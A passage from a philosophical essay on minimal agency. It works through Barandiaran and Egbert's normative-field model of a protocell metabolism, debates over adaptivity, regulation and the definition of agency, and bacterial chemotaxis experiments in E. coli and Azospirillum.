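where k_b, k_f and k_d set the speeds of the backward reaction, the forward reaction and the decay. The backward reaction needs three units of A to meet, so its rate depends on the cube of A, while the forward reaction needs two and depends on the square. Dividing by 6 and 2 avoids counting the same three or two units more than once. Barandiaran and Egbert set k_b to 0.45 and the other two constants to 1, which gives

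dA/dt = −0.075A³ + 0.5FA² − A

When A is very small, A² and A³ are much smaller, so decay outweighs the other terms and A shrinks. A also shrinks when it is very large, because the cubed term then outweighs the others. A can grow only between these extremes, and only with enough food.

The metabolism is in equilibrium when dA/dt is zero. Taking out a factor of A gives

dA/dt = A(−0.075A² + 0.5FA − 1)

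so one equilibrium is always A = 0. Any others make the bracket zero. If F stays at 1.4, this means that 0.075A² − 0.7A + 1 = 0, and the quadratic formula gives

A = (0.7 ± √(0.49 − 0.3)) / 0.15

or about 1.76 and 7.57. A grows between these two values and shrinks outside them. The equilibrium at 7.57 is therefore stable, because A returns to it from either side, and the one at 1.76 is unstable. With the same food, a cell that starts with A at 1.8 grows to 7.57, while one that starts at 1.7 dwindles to nothing.

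For any other food level F, the number under the square root is 0.25F² − 0.3, which is negative when F is below √1.2, or about 1.095 (Barandiaran and Egbert give 1.09). Below this threshold the only equilibrium is A = 0, so a cell starves whatever its initial size. At the threshold, the two living equilibria coincide at an A of about 3.65, and they move apart as F increases.

These results divide the possible combinations of A and F into four regions.

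- *Viable*: F is above the threshold and A is above the unstable equilibrium. The cell will survive if its conditions stay as they are.
- *Precarious*: the cell is alive but will die unless F rises.
- *Terminal*: the cell is alive, but F cannot rise fast enough to save it.
- *Dead*: A is zero.

A can fall even when the cell is in the viable region. If A is 10 and F is 1.4, A falls quickly, but only to 7.57. The name "precarious region" may mislead, because even a viable cell is precarious in the tradition's usual sense that it lasts only as long as it keeps working.

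The line between the viable and precarious regions follows from the reactions, but the terminal region requires an additional assumption. Under the equation alone, enough food could rescue any cell with some A left, although when A is 0.1, F would have to exceed 20. Barandiaran and Egbert therefore assume that something in the cell, such as its membrane's maximum permeability, limits how quickly F can rise. They don't specify this limit, so the edge of the terminal region is illustrative.

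### How much has to change

Suppose that A is 3 and F is 1.0. Then

dA/dt = −2.025 + 4.5 − 3 = −0.525

so the metabolism is shrinking at 0.525 per unit of time. Now suppose that F suddenly jumps to a higher level and stays there. A will grow if the bracket in the factored equation is positive, which requires

F > 2/A + 0.15A

With A at 3, the right-hand side is about 1.12, so a small jump in F is enough to save the cell. If F instead stays at 1.0, A falls to 2 after about 1.8 units of time, and F would then have to exceed 1.3. By the time A reaches 1, the cell is weaker still and F would have to exceed 2.15.

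Barandiaran and Egbert define the normative field by a steady increase in F, which the sudden jump simplifies. For each precarious state, the field gives the smallest constant rate at which F must rise to bring the cell into the viable region before it enters the terminal one. In a numerical solution for the same cell, ignoring any limit on F, A falls to about 2.6 and then recovers if F rises by 0.1 per unit of time. If F rises by only 0.05, it still passes 1.12, but the cell dies because it has already shrunk too far for that level to save it.

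On a graph of the field, each precarious state has an arrow whose length shows how fast F has to rise. The arrows are long where A and F are both low, and short where A is high, because a large cell has more time. In his later paper on malfunction, Barandiaran gives two reasons for using a steady rate. Organisms can rarely go from meeting none of a need to meeting all of it at once. Also, if only the final amount mattered, an animal would not have to eat until the last moment before it was too late. With a steady rate, an animal with large reserves has to start eating, but only slowly.

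The field helps with the ambiguities in Di Paolo's definition if we take his boundary to be the edge of the terminal region. A cell is then "sufficiently close" to the boundary when it is in the precarious region, and the field measures how strong a response it needs. In the viable region the field is zero, so no change is required. Oddly, a viable cell that moves steadily towards poorer water therefore needs no correction by this measure until it enters the precarious region, although Di Paolo might already count its movement as a dangerous tendency.

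### Simulated cells in search of food

Barandiaran and Egbert next let the cell change F by moving. They placed it on a flat surface where food was most plentiful at one point and decreased steadily with distance from it. Like some bacteria, the cell swam straight while it detected an increase in food and turned at random when it detected a decrease. Each reading included a random error, so the cell sometimes misjudged the change.

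They ran three such cells for five units of time, starting at different distances from the food. One drifted slightly away from the food, then turned towards it when A had fallen to about 2, but could not get there fast enough and died. Another started in the precarious region, approached the food, wandered off, reached the viable region, left it and finally returned to stay. The third also survived. Barandiaran and Egbert say that the cell that wandered off made mistakes even though it survived, a kind of failure that the all-or-nothing account could not describe.

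They define norm-following behaviour as behaviour whose effect on the cell's condition correlates positively with the normative field. In this model, the behaviour has to raise F when the field requires a rise, but not necessarily fast enough for the cell to survive. The cell that died was therefore following the norm in its last attempt to reach the food. That seems right, since someone who runs for a train and misses it was still trying to catch it.

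A further simulation removed chance. The cell always moved straight towards the richest point at a speed proportional to its distance x from it, with

F = 2e^(−x²)

dx/dt = −0.1x

Combining these equations gives the rate at which swimming increases the cell's food:

dF/dt = 0.2F·ln(2/F)

F now rises towards 2, the level at the richest point. At that level, the cell's metabolism has a stable living equilibrium at an A of about 12.2, an unstable one at about 1.09, and the usual one at zero. Many cells that would have died had they stayed still now survive. Barandiaran and Egbert divide the precarious states into the *adaptive region*, from which behaviour can rescue the cell, and the *futile region*, from which it cannot.

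The cell with A at 3 and F at 1.0 is in the adaptive region. Its food at first rises by about 0.14 per unit of time, and a steady rise of 0.1 would have been enough. If the cell had the same A but started where F was only 0.2, it would take almost seven units of time to reach the threshold of 1.095, and by then it would have almost no A left. In this environment, a cell cannot recover once A falls below 1.09, because it would not grow even at the richest point.

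Unlike the terminal region, the futile region depends on the environment and on how well the cell can move. We can therefore use it to separate a cell's failures from the effects of a hostile environment, at least in a model where we know all the possible movements. But for a cell that turns at random, a state counts as adaptive if even one very lucky path leads out, so a cell in the adaptive region may still be unlikely to survive.

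The simulated cells are not meant to be complete agents. Barandiaran and Egbert accept that a single self-amplifying reaction is not enough for individuality, and that swimming driven wholly by the surrounding food does not meet the requirement of interactional asymmetry. They also leave out how norms can change. Animals exposed gradually to a poison, for example, may come to tolerate doses that would once have killed them, so the viable region can move.

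A more serious limitation is that the swimming does not respond to A, and works only because more food is always good for the cell in the model. The swimming follows norms by Barandiaran and Egbert's definition, but it isn't adaptive by Di Paolo's, because the cell has no mechanism for distinguishing a dangerous tendency in its own condition from a harmless one. The literature uses "adaptive" both for behaviour that helps a system survive and for behaviour that responds to a threat, and the swimming is adaptive only in the first sense.

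### Degrees of malfunction

In the 2025 paper, Barandiaran applies the normative field to the parts of an organism. He is responding to an account by Cristian Saborido, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, in which a part malfunctions if it fails to adjust when a regulatory mechanism shifts the body into a new way of maintaining itself. Moreno and Mossio's example is a coronary artery that works at rest but does not widen enough when danger makes the heart beat faster.

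Barandiaran objects that this leaves out ordinary cases of malfunction. An artery may stiffen and restrict the flow of blood while the body is at rest, causing damage over time. The regulator can also malfunction, as when the nervous system fails to respond to danger. He thinks Saborido, Moreno and Mossio excluded such cases because they assumed that basic functions are all or nothing, which left only regulation to account for degrees of failure.

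Given the normative field, a part functions properly if its effects correlate positively with the field and are fast enough. The cell with A at 3 and F at 1.0 illustrates how a part can malfunction.

| What the mechanism supplying food does | What happens to the cell | Barandiaran's term |
|---|---|---|
| Raises F by 0.1 per unit of time | Recovers | Functioning |
| Raises F by 0.05 per unit of time | Dies, because the help comes too slowly | Subfunction |
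| Lowers F | Dies sooner | Malfunction |
| Leaves F unchanged | Dies | Nonfunction |

The last three cases all end in death, but they need different remedies. A mechanism that is too slow needs to speed up, while one that works in the wrong direction would do more harm if it ran faster. Nonfunction is a fault only when the organism needs the part to do something, so a closed food channel in a well-fed cell is not defective. Malfunction is harder to distinguish from nonfunction. Barandiaran counts a part that operates at random as malfunctioning, but its effects might cancel out and leave the field unaffected, which is also his criterion for nonfunction.

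A cell may lack food because its membrane takes in too little or because it swims too slowly, and the field by itself does not show which. Barandiaran suggests simulating a change in one part at a time, within the range its mechanism allows, to see whether that change alone would meet the need. If the membrane is already taking in food as fast as it can, the next step is to test the swimming. If an inhibitor has blocked the membrane's channels, the search goes back further, perhaps to a missing enzyme that would have neutralized the inhibitor. The missing enzyme is then responsible for the fault that appears in the channels.

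Compensation makes faults harder to detect. When one kidney is damaged, the other can enlarge and filter more blood, so total filtration stays normal and the body seems unimpaired. Barandiaran replies that years of overwork scar the healthy kidney and eventually reduce its function. This harm lets us call the damaged kidney dysfunctional without referring to evolution or to an average body. If losing a part did no harm, now or later, his account would give us much less reason to call the loss a dysfunction.

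### Whether a minimal agent has to be adaptive

Some definitions in the same tradition do not require adaptivity. For Mossio, a system is an agent if its own organization enables its behaviour and the behaviour helps to maintain that organization. Imagine a simple cell with a pump that removes sodium at a constant rate. The cell's metabolism builds and powers the pump, and without the pump the cell would swell and burst. This cell seems to be an agent by Mossio's definition. But the pump does not respond to rises or falls in the sodium inside the cell, so it does not make the cell adaptive in Di Paolo's sense.

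Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) give some support to the less demanding view. They argue that in the most basic autonomous systems, building the system and acting on the environment are two aspects of one organization, separable only in thought. If pumping out sodium is part of how such a cell makes itself, requiring a further capacity before calling it an agent may seem artificial.

The 2009 paper by Barandiaran and colleagues supports both sides. Its full definition requires the system to alter its coupling with the environment, but the alteration only has to help maintain some of the system's processes to count as adaptive. The definition does not mention detecting a threat. Elsewhere, they write that an agent's interaction must involve compensating for deviations from a norm, which is much closer to Di Paolo's requirement.

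Barandiaran and Egbert's model weakens one argument for that requirement. The metabolism already had better and worse states before they added swimming. With A at 3, a cell is better off with F at 1.4, where it will grow, than at 1.0, where it will starve. So a self-producing system can do better or worse without being adaptive, even though the definition of autopoiesis does not mention degrees. An adaptive system also acts in response to that difference.

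This seems a good reason to require adaptivity for agency, but not for having norms. The cell with the constant pump has needs, and its pump meets one of them. But if conditions changed so that the pump ran too slowly or too fast, the cell could not correct it. Such a cell seems to benefit from its interaction with the environment without regulating it.

The answer may also depend on which minimal agent we mean. In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, Moreno distinguishes the simplest agent we know of from the simplest that could exist, whether someone makes it or it arises at the origin of life. According to Barandiaran, all known forms of life regulate themselves continuously, so the simplest known agent is adaptive. A protocell with a constant pump might still be a candidate for the simplest possible agent. Moreno argues that even researchers who want to build such agents ultimately need to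 study how biology produced them.

### A dedicated regulator or the whole system

Writers in the tradition also disagree about what does the regulating. In *Biological regulation* (2016), Leonardo Bich, Mossio, Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno argued that regulation requires a dedicated subsystem that can vary independently of the basic metabolism it controls. They wanted to distinguish regulation from stability. In Barandiaran and Egbert's model, if F is 1.4 and something reduces A from 7.57 to 5, A grows back without any mechanism monitoring it. By contrast, some bacteria have a genetic switch that turns on production of enzymes for digesting lactose. The switch responds to a particular change and moves the cell to a different way of feeding itself.

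This proposal avoids Ashby's difficulty with the pendulum, which returns to its resting position but has no subsystem that regulates it. It also gives biologists something definite to look for.

Barandiaran and colleagues take the opposite view in a footnote to their 2009 paper, defending their requirement that the agent as a whole produce the modulation. They say this seems to be a matter of logic, because a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the agent's state cannot be sensitive to the norms the agent establishes.

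However, the footnote's argument is a good reason to reject only regulators that work in isolation from the rest of the cell. The lactose switch isn't isolated, because what it does depends on which sugars have entered the cell, and the cell has to supply the energy and materials to make the enzymes. A subsystem can therefore vary independently of the metabolism and still be connected to it.

Ashby's thermostat example suggests how the two views could fit together. In a gas thermostat, heat expands a capsule, which moves a lever and turns down the gas. Reversing one of these connections will probably make the device unstable, so that heat leads to more heat. Ashby concluded that stability belongs to the combination and not to any part, but the capsule still has the specialized function of sensing temperature. An organism could similarly have specialized regulators even if successful regulation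 depended on how all its parts worked together.

In Moreno and Mossio's account, the basic self-maintaining processes can continue by themselves in stable conditions, and regulation takes over when something disrupts them. Barandiaran later doubted that any real organism has such a self-sufficient base. Suppose that the cell in the model burst whenever A reached 3.5. Every stable living equilibrium is at 3.65 or above, so with a constant supply of food the cell would eventually starve or burst after the slightest disturbance. It could survive only by repeatedly raising and lowering its food intake, and this regulation would be part of its basic self-maintenance.

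He also points out that regulators and the processes they regulate are thoroughly mixed. A typical complex cell can make about 30,000 different proteins, which speed up thousands of reactions involving many hundreds of small molecules. These molecules also control the enzymes that speed up the reactions, by binding to them and changing their activity. Most regulation acts on other regulators. It is usually gradual, as when the heart speeds up a little on a flight of stairs, and only sometimes a switch between two ways of living.

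These facts count against a strict division between a basic layer and a regulatory one, but they don't show that dedicated regulators are impossible. Barandiaran allows that there may be real differences between the two kinds of organization, and denies only that each has its own kind of norm. If that is right, whether a regulator is specialized matters less than whether it responds to the agent's condition. An experimenter could test for such a response by giving the same outside signal to a starving cell and a well-fed one. If the regulator responded identically in both, and in every other state of the cell, it would be the kind of isolated controller that the footnote excludes.

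## The complete definition and the cases it sorts

An agent has to meet the conditions of individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. Barandiaran and colleagues also wanted to describe the kind of system that meets them. In their full definition, a system S is an agent for a particular coupling C with an environment E if and only if two clauses hold.

- *The autonomy clause*: S is an open autonomous system in E. This means that
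  - S is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other process in the network, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down in isolation from the rest;
  - E consists of the outside processes that can affect S and that S affects;
  - S depends on certain conditions, which S itself specifies and which depend in turn on E.
- *The modulation clause*: S modulates C adaptively. This means that
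  - the constraints that determine the coupling change, and the change depends on S;
  - the change helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

A protocell that opens its membrane wider when it runs short of food satisfies both clauses. S is the network of reactions together with the membrane, E includes the food, and C is the exchange across the membrane. Opening the membrane changes how fast food enters, and the extra food keeps the reactions going.

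Because the definition concerns a particular coupling, the same body can be an agent in one respect but not in another. When a surgeon cuts into a patient, the patient can do nothing about it. Meanwhile, the patient's blood clots at the edges of the cut, which reduces the bleeding and helps keep the patient alive. By the definition, the patient's body is an agent in controlling the bleeding but not in the cutting.

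It sounds odd to call clotting something the patient does. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, suggests an explanation by attributing unconscious bodily processes to the organism, whose goal is survival, and activities such as voting or writing a book to the person. The definition can accommodate her distinction because it allows different self-maintaining networks in the same body. We therefore have to specify both the system and the coupling when we ask whether someone is acting.

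### From the definition to the three conditions

Barandiaran and colleagues call their definition generative because it describes an organization that produces the three conditions, rather than only listing them. Similarly, defining acids as substances that give up hydrogen ions helps explain why they turn litmus red, which a definition that only listed their sour taste and effect on litmus would not do.

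Individuality follows from the autonomy clause, because processes that need one another form a unit whether or not anyone observes them. The clause may admit too many individuals, as in the pendulum clock example, but that doesn't affect the derivation. Asymmetry follows almost immediately from the modulation clause, which requires the change in the coupling to depend on S.

Normativity is harder to derive. The autonomy clause supplies a standard, since S needs certain conditions and may not get them. The modulation clause connects the interaction to this standard by requiring the change to help maintain S. Read literally, however, this requirement excludes failed actions. A bacterium that swims towards a chemical it cannot digest gains nothing, so it would not be an agent for that coupling, even though the possibility of failure was supposed to be the mark of a norm. The short version of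 the definition avoids this problem by requiring only that the system be "capable of" adaptive regulation. The modulation clause seems best read in the same way, as a requirement about what such changes generally do for the system.

The clause also admits lucky accidents. Suppose a Parkinson's patient's hand shakes so much that mosquitoes cannot settle on it. The hand would shake just as much if there were no mosquitoes, but the shaking still changes the contact between skin and insects, depends on the patient's body, and prevents some blood loss. Considering the general effect of the shaking doesn't exclude this case, because the benefit may occur regularly where mosquitoes are common.

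Barandiaran and colleagues don't intend this result, because they write elsewhere that the need to counteract a threat guides an agent's actions. De Jaegher and Froese exclude the tremor in *On the Role of Social Interaction in Individual Agency* (2009), from the same special issue. They define an agent as an autonomous system capable of sense-making, which means dealing with its surroundings according to how they affect its continued existence. Sense-making requires adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense, so the system must detect and counteract a drift towards breakdown. This definition gives normativity a stronger basis, because the system's own condition has to influence what it does.

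### Five cases and their verdicts

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases. The last involves chemotaxis, in which a cell swims towards or away from a chemical.

| Interaction | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No: the container holds it together | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes: the cell produces and maintains itself, including its membrane | No: the cell's organization does not cause the flow | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
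| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes: the body produces and maintains itself | Yes: the body powers and produces the movements | No: the movements do not respond to any norm of the body | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes: the kitten produces and repairs itself | No: the mother drives the interaction | Yes: the warmth keeps the kitten's temperature within viable limits | No |
| Bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism | Yes: the cell produces and maintains itself, including its membrane | Yes: the cell powers and produces the movements | Yes: the cell regulates the interaction, which is directly linked to its self-maintenance | Yes |

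The gas fails all three conditions because it fails individuality. Without an individual, nothing can be the source of the interaction or be better or worse off because of it. The tremor is meant to show that a system can be the source of an interaction that follows no norm, while osmosis and the kitten show that an interaction can benefit a system that isn't its source. The table omits individuals that meet neither of the other conditions, such as a cell that bursts when too much water enters. The cell neither controls the flow nor benefits from it. The bacterium is the only agent in the table, and it qualifies because the state of its metabolism influences how it swims.

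The table's verdict that osmosis meets the normativity condition is doubtful. In their main discussion, Barandiaran and colleagues describe normativity as active regulation that can succeed or fail. A cell undergoing passive osmosis regulates nothing. That is why it fails the asymmetry condition, and by this standard it should fail the normativity condition too. The table seems to apply a looser standard, which requires only that the interaction turn out well by the system's own norms.

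The choice between these standards affects the whole account. Barandiaran and colleagues claim that each of the three conditions is necessary and that no two are sufficient. On the strict standard, however, normativity alone would be sufficient, because only a distinct system that modulates an interaction can regulate it, so normativity already includes individuality and asymmetry.

On the loose standard the conditions are more independent, but all three together are not sufficient. The kitten might squirm while its mother lies against it, letting some of the warmth escape. The kitten is an individual, it changes the contact between them, and the interaction as a whole still keeps it warm. It meets all three conditions, but it isn't regulating its temperature. The full definition excludes this case because it requires the change itself to help keep the kitten warm.

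So the three conditions, as the table applies them, don't imply the definition. The strict standard brings them closer to it, but they still don't include precarious processes that sustain one another. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a network of such processes can produce individuality and norms. They don't rule out other sources, so the "only if" in their definition is best taken as a hypothesis.

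### Tremors and reflexes

The tremor may not meet the asymmetry condition either. Barandiaran and colleagues count the patient as its source because the body powers and produces the movements. But their account of asymmetry depends on what modulates the interaction, not on what supplies the energy, and it requires the agent as a whole to do the modulating. A Parkinson's tremor arises from faulty signalling in the brain circuits that control movement. It usually lessens when the patient moves the limb on purpose, so these circuits are not completely isolated from the rest of the nervous system. But if the tremor still counts as the work of a part rather than the whole patient, it fails the asymmetry condition, and the table has no clear example of asymmetry without normativity.

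Tomczyk also doubts that we can always distinguish a movement that is adaptive in principle but inaccurate from one that is dysfunctional from the start. When a patient with a shaking hand spills coffee from a cup, the grip is an action that partly fails, while the shaking isn't an action at all. We can often tell them apart by what each responds to, since the grip tightens when the cup begins to slip, while the shaking doesn't depend on whether it slips. But both affect the coupling between the hand and the cup at the same moment, so we have to ask whether the patient is an agent for each change to the coupling, not just for the coupling as a whole.

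Reflexes present the opposite difficulty, because they serve the body. When someone touches a hot pan, a circuit through the spinal cord begins to pull the hand away before the person feels pain. The movement depends on the body and protects it, so it satisfies the literal wording of the modulation clause. But if the circuit works independently of the rest of the body, it violates the requirement that the whole agent produce the modulation. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore left the status of reflexes open.

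The answer probably differs between reflexes. Someone carrying a hot dish can often hold on long enough to put it down, so the rest of the nervous system has some influence on whether the hand lets go. A reflex that worked exactly the same way whatever the state of the body would be more like a car's airbag, which protects the driver but isn't something the driver does. Such a reflex doesn't seem to be an action, but ruling it out requires adding the whole-agent condition, which the definition doesn't include.

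### Kittens that cry and patients who consent

The kitten in the table does nothing to get warm, but a newborn kitten that gets cold usually cries, and its mother often comes. The cry depends on the kitten's condition and brings the mother closer, which helps restore the kitten's temperature. The mother supplies the movement and the heat, but this doesn't rule out agency, since a gliding bird also acts while the wind supplies most of the energy. By the full definition, the crying kitten is an agent for its own warming if crying brings its mother reliably enough to count as modulation.

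The mother's status is less clear. Barandiaran and colleagues say that she drives the interaction, but the modulation clause counts a change only if it helps maintain the system that makes it. Warming the kitten maintains the kitten and uses the mother's energy. A surgeon's work similarly maintains the patient. The mother and the surgeon are the most obvious agents here, but they fail the definition unless we count habits of care or professional skills among the processes that make them up. Like the spawning salmon, these examples suggest that an agent's actions need not serve its own maintenance.

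In *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, Cummins (2014) emphasizes that attributions of agency depend closely on the observer. According to Tomczyk, Cummins argues that if we treat the cat family as one system, the source of the kitten's movement is inside that system and all three conditions hold. Read literally, the autonomy clause permits this, because every process in the mother or the kitten already has partners within the same animal. Adding Montévil and Mossio's rule that a system must not split into two closed sets would improve the definition by excluding such combinations.

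Barandiaran and colleagues discuss a surgical patient alongside the kitten. The patient benefits from an operation without being its source. This is clearly true of an unconscious accident victim, but a patient who has chosen the operation changes the conditions that make it possible by booking it, signing the consent form and lying down on the table, much as a diver makes the fall possible by jumping. Once the anaesthetic takes effect, the patient can no longer change anything.

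Even so, we say that the diver dives, but not that the patient performs the operation. This seems to be because the surgeon, unlike gravity, keeps deciding what to do. The definition doesn't distinguish between changing a coupling directly and getting another agent to change it. It allows both the patient and the surgeon to count as agents for the operation, but doesn't explain why only the surgeon performs it.

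### Pregnancy

Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher argue that in pregnancy both organisms are active from the time the embryo implants in the uterus, rather than one acting while the other merely benefits. By then, the embryo is a hollow ball of cells with an outer layer it has produced itself. The embryo releases a hormone that removes substances preventing it from sticking to the lining of the uterus. With the help of a receptor molecule, it then rolls along the lining until it finds a receptive place.

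To attach firmly, the embryo also needs the lining to turn some of its cells into specialized types that support implantation. The embryo and the lining must coordinate within a short period. According to clinical studies that Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher cite, about 75 per cent of pregnancy losses occur at this stage.

They conclude that the implanting embryo meets all three conditions. It produces its own boundary, acts on the constraints that the uterus imposes, and follows the norms of its metabolism and gene expression. They accept that it is unclear whether the embryo's or the uterus's activity does more to determine whether implantation succeeds. This supports treating asymmetry as a condition that both the embryo and the uterus can meet, since each modifies the same attachment.

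The mother's side fits the definition less well. Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher say that mother and embryo both depend on their relation for their existence while it lasts. The embryo does, since it dies if it fails to attach, but a woman normally survives a failed implantation and may not notice it. Her body's support for the embryo therefore doesn't obviously maintain her own processes. By the modulation clause, her body would, oddly, be more clearly an agent when its immune system attacked an embryo that could not survive than when it accepted a healthy one.

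Later in pregnancy, a fetal reflex can become part of something the whole organism regulates. Around the eighth week, circuits in the spinal cord produce sudden jerks that throw the body upwards and shift its limbs. A hand may touch the face, and feedback from such contacts gradually allows the fetus to adjust its movements. From about the tenth week, it also makes breathing movements, although the placenta supplies its oxygen. These movements help control the pressure of the fluid in its lungs, so they serve a present need as well as being practice for breathing air.

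Mother and fetus also influence each other's movements. The philosopher Jane Lymer describes sitting in a rocking chair at night to calm her restless fetus until they could both sleep. The fetus had disturbed her rest, and her rocking changed how it moved. Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher caution that agency in this technical sense doesn't settle moral questions, since researchers also attribute it to bacteria and plants.

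### Whether agency belongs to situations

If two organisms regulate one interaction, agency might seem to belong to the whole situation as much as to either of them. McGann argues for this in *Situated Agency*, starting from the 2009 definition. He reasons that if agency consists in modulating a coupling, it occurs between an agent and its environment, not inside the agent. He accepts that there can be agency in a situation only if it contains agents.

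The definition already allows for much of this, because it makes a system an agent only with respect to a particular coupling with its environment. But the situation itself doesn't therefore act, just as buying requires a seller but is done only by the buyer.

McGann's argument about norms is stronger. He borrows the philosopher Erik Rietveld's example of a tailor, whose cutting depends on the garment, the fabric, the tools and current fashions, so the standards for a good cut are not wholly inside the tailor. McGann also draws on the psychologist Roger Barker, who began studying everyday life in a small American town in the 1940s. Barker's team found that only about half of what people did was a response to someone else's behaviour. The team could also predict some aspects of children's behaviour better from whether they were in a drugstore, an arithmetic class or a basketball game than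 from what it knew about each child. Barker called such combinations of a place and its usual activities behaviour settings.

These findings show that settings strongly influence what people do, but they don't show whose norms people are following. A pupil who whispers during arithmetic breaks a norm of the class and may be doing what he wants. Barandiaran and colleagues require the individual to have internalized a social norm, and they also suggest that success or failure should have some effect on that individual. This distinguishes a pupil who cares about the rule from one who merely obeys it. But McGann is right that we could not discover what makes a good cut by studying the tailor alone, because the content of a norm can depend on the situation. Whether the norm matters to the tailor still depends on the tailor.

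McGann also speculates that some institutions may be agents. A behaviour setting seems to fail the individuality condition because its physical parts, such as the walls of a committee room, don't maintain themselves. But an institution might meet the condition if it persists by organizing people's activity, roughly as a body persists through the activity of its cells. He adds that interactional asymmetry need not be a "zero-sum game", so an institution could act through its members without reducing their agency.

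De Jaegher and Froese agree that a social interaction can become autonomous, but as McGann notes, they don't regard it as an agent, because we wouldn't normally say that an interaction has a perspective. The modulation clause provides a more definite test. When two people trying to pass in a corridor keep stepping to the same side, their movements briefly sustain the encounter, but the encounter doesn't change its relation to anything outside it to continue. A university that lowers its entry requirements when applications fall changes its relation to applicants, which helps keep the university going.

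### Whether the conditions are sufficient

Barandiaran and colleagues believe the three conditions are jointly sufficient because they find it very difficult to conceive of a system that meets all three and isn't an agent. This is weak evidence, since people who develop a set of criteria may not be the best at imagining exceptions. The university is one possible exception, at least for anyone who thinks that only its staff can act.

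Tomczyk argues that a person and a computer program can depend on each other so closely during a task that they form a single agent. She accepts this implication, but others could take it as a counterexample. The full definition is more restrictive here than the three conditions. Its autonomy clause requires every process in the system, including those in the computer, to depend on others in the network and help sustain them, but Tomczyk says that only the human part sets the combined system's boundaries.

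Sweating is a harder case because it satisfies even the strict standard of normativity. When a person's temperature rises, the body sweats, which increases heat loss and helps keep the temperature within viable limits. The response involves the brain, the nerves and the circulation, so it isn't the work of an isolated mechanism. Yet most of us would not say that sweating is something a person does in the sense that waving is.

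Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the organism acts even though the person doesn't. This would be consistent, since they already accept that a cell can act by pumping ions. But it would weaken their argument for sufficiency, which relies on the conditions having no outstanding conflict with our intuitions. Steward (2009) argues in *Animal Agency* that we cannot settle what an agent is by choosing a definition, because we acquire a basic concept of agency before we have fully developed concepts of belief and desire. If she is right, anyone who calls sweating an action has to explain how this fits the concept we already have.

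Barandiaran and colleagues partly accept this constraint, since they want their definition to capture ordinary usage as well as be precise. They also present it as a proposal that they may revise in light of experiments and models. So the best reason to classify sweating with swimming would be that the same kind of organization explains both, even if ordinary speakers would call only swimming an action.

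## The swimming bacterium: does its behaviour answer to its metabolism?

Barandiaran and colleagues classified five cases and counted only one as an agent, a bacterium whose metabolism influences how it swims. For decades, most microbiologists believed that *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium whose swimming they understand best, follows chemicals without any influence from its metabolism. If they were right, *E. coli* might not fit the theory's simplest example of an agent.

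### Runs, tumbles and a short memory

The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims by rotating its thread-like flagella. When the motors at their base turn anticlockwise, the cell moves in a nearly straight line, called a run. When they turn clockwise, the cell tumbles on the spot and ends up facing a roughly random direction. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked one cell for 29.5 seconds and counted 26 runs, at an average speed of 21 micrometres per second. In *Cellular Motility*, Lecuit reproduces this cell's path beside that of a mutant that cannot follow chemicals. The mutant swam well but made a single run in 7.2 seconds.

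The cell delays its next tumble while conditions are improving, which moves it towards food on average even though it cannot steer. Suppose it moves along a line at 20 micrometres per second and is equally likely to go either way after a tumble. If runs towards the food last 1.2 seconds on average and runs away from it last 1 second, one run in each direction takes the cell an average of 24 micrometres forwards and 20 back. It gains 4 micrometres every 2.2 seconds, or about 1.8 micrometres per second.

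To do this, the cell has to detect whether the concentration of a chemical is rising. *Coupling metabolism and chemotaxis-dependent behaviours by energy taxis receptors* (Alexandre, 2010) describes how the signalling pathway works when the cell swims towards an attractant.

1. Molecules of the attractant bind to receptors in the cell's membrane, which makes an enzyme called CheA less active.
2. CheA normally adds phosphate to a protein called CheY, so the amount of CheY carrying phosphate falls.
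3. CheY with phosphate makes the motors switch to clockwise rotation. With less of it, the cell tumbles less often and the run continues.
4. Another enzyme slowly adds methyl groups to the receptors, which brings CheA back to its usual activity.

The number of methyl groups lags behind changes in concentration, so it reflects the concentration a moment earlier. When the concentration stops rising, the cell soon returns to its usual tumbling rate, however much attractant surrounds it.

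### Adler's evidence that digestion is irrelevant

None of these steps depends on whether the attractant feeds the cell. Metabolism builds the receptors and powers the motors, but the pathway could respond the same way in a starving cell as in a well-fed one. If it did, it would be the kind of isolated controller whose activity Barandiaran and colleagues do not count as the agent's own.

In 1969 Julius Adler published experiments that tested whether bacteria sense the energy they get from food, as many microbiologists once thought. He put a thin glass tube containing a chemical into a drop of liquid full of *E. coli*, waited an hour, and counted the bacteria that had swum inside. A tube of glucose contained about 187,000. A tube of glycerol contained no more than the few thousand that wander into a tube without any attractant, although *E. coli* can live on glycerol as its only source of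 carbon and energy.

Adler also tested the products of digestion. *E. coli* converts the amino acid serine into pyruvate, which it then burns for energy. The cells swam strongly towards serine but ignored pyruvate. If they had been sensing energy or some later product of serine, pyruvate should have attracted them too.

Adler found that mutants without the three enzymes that break down galactose still swam towards it. Their response peaked at a slightly lower concentration than that of normal cells, perhaps because normal cells consumed the sugar and so altered the gradient. Other mutants could metabolize a chemical but no longer swam towards it. Adler concluded that metabolizing a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for attraction, and that the cells detect the chemicals themselves.

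### Bacteria that follow their energy supply

Later researchers found almost the opposite in *Azospirillum brasilense*, a soil bacterium that lives around the roots of cereals and grasses. *Energy Taxis Is the Dominant Behavior in Azospirillum brasilense* (Alexandre, Greer and Zhulin, 2000) compared how well the cells grew on various chemicals with how strongly the same chemicals attracted them.

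| Chemical | Time for the cells to double in number on it (minutes) | Lowest concentration that attracted them (micromolar) | Duration of their response (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malate | 120 | 1 | 78 |
| Fructose | 150 | 1 | 48 |
| Galactose | 295 | 7.5 | 25 |
| Proline | 495 | 10 | 14 |
| Glycerol | 770 | 100 | 18 |
| Alanine | 820 | 1,000 | 10 |

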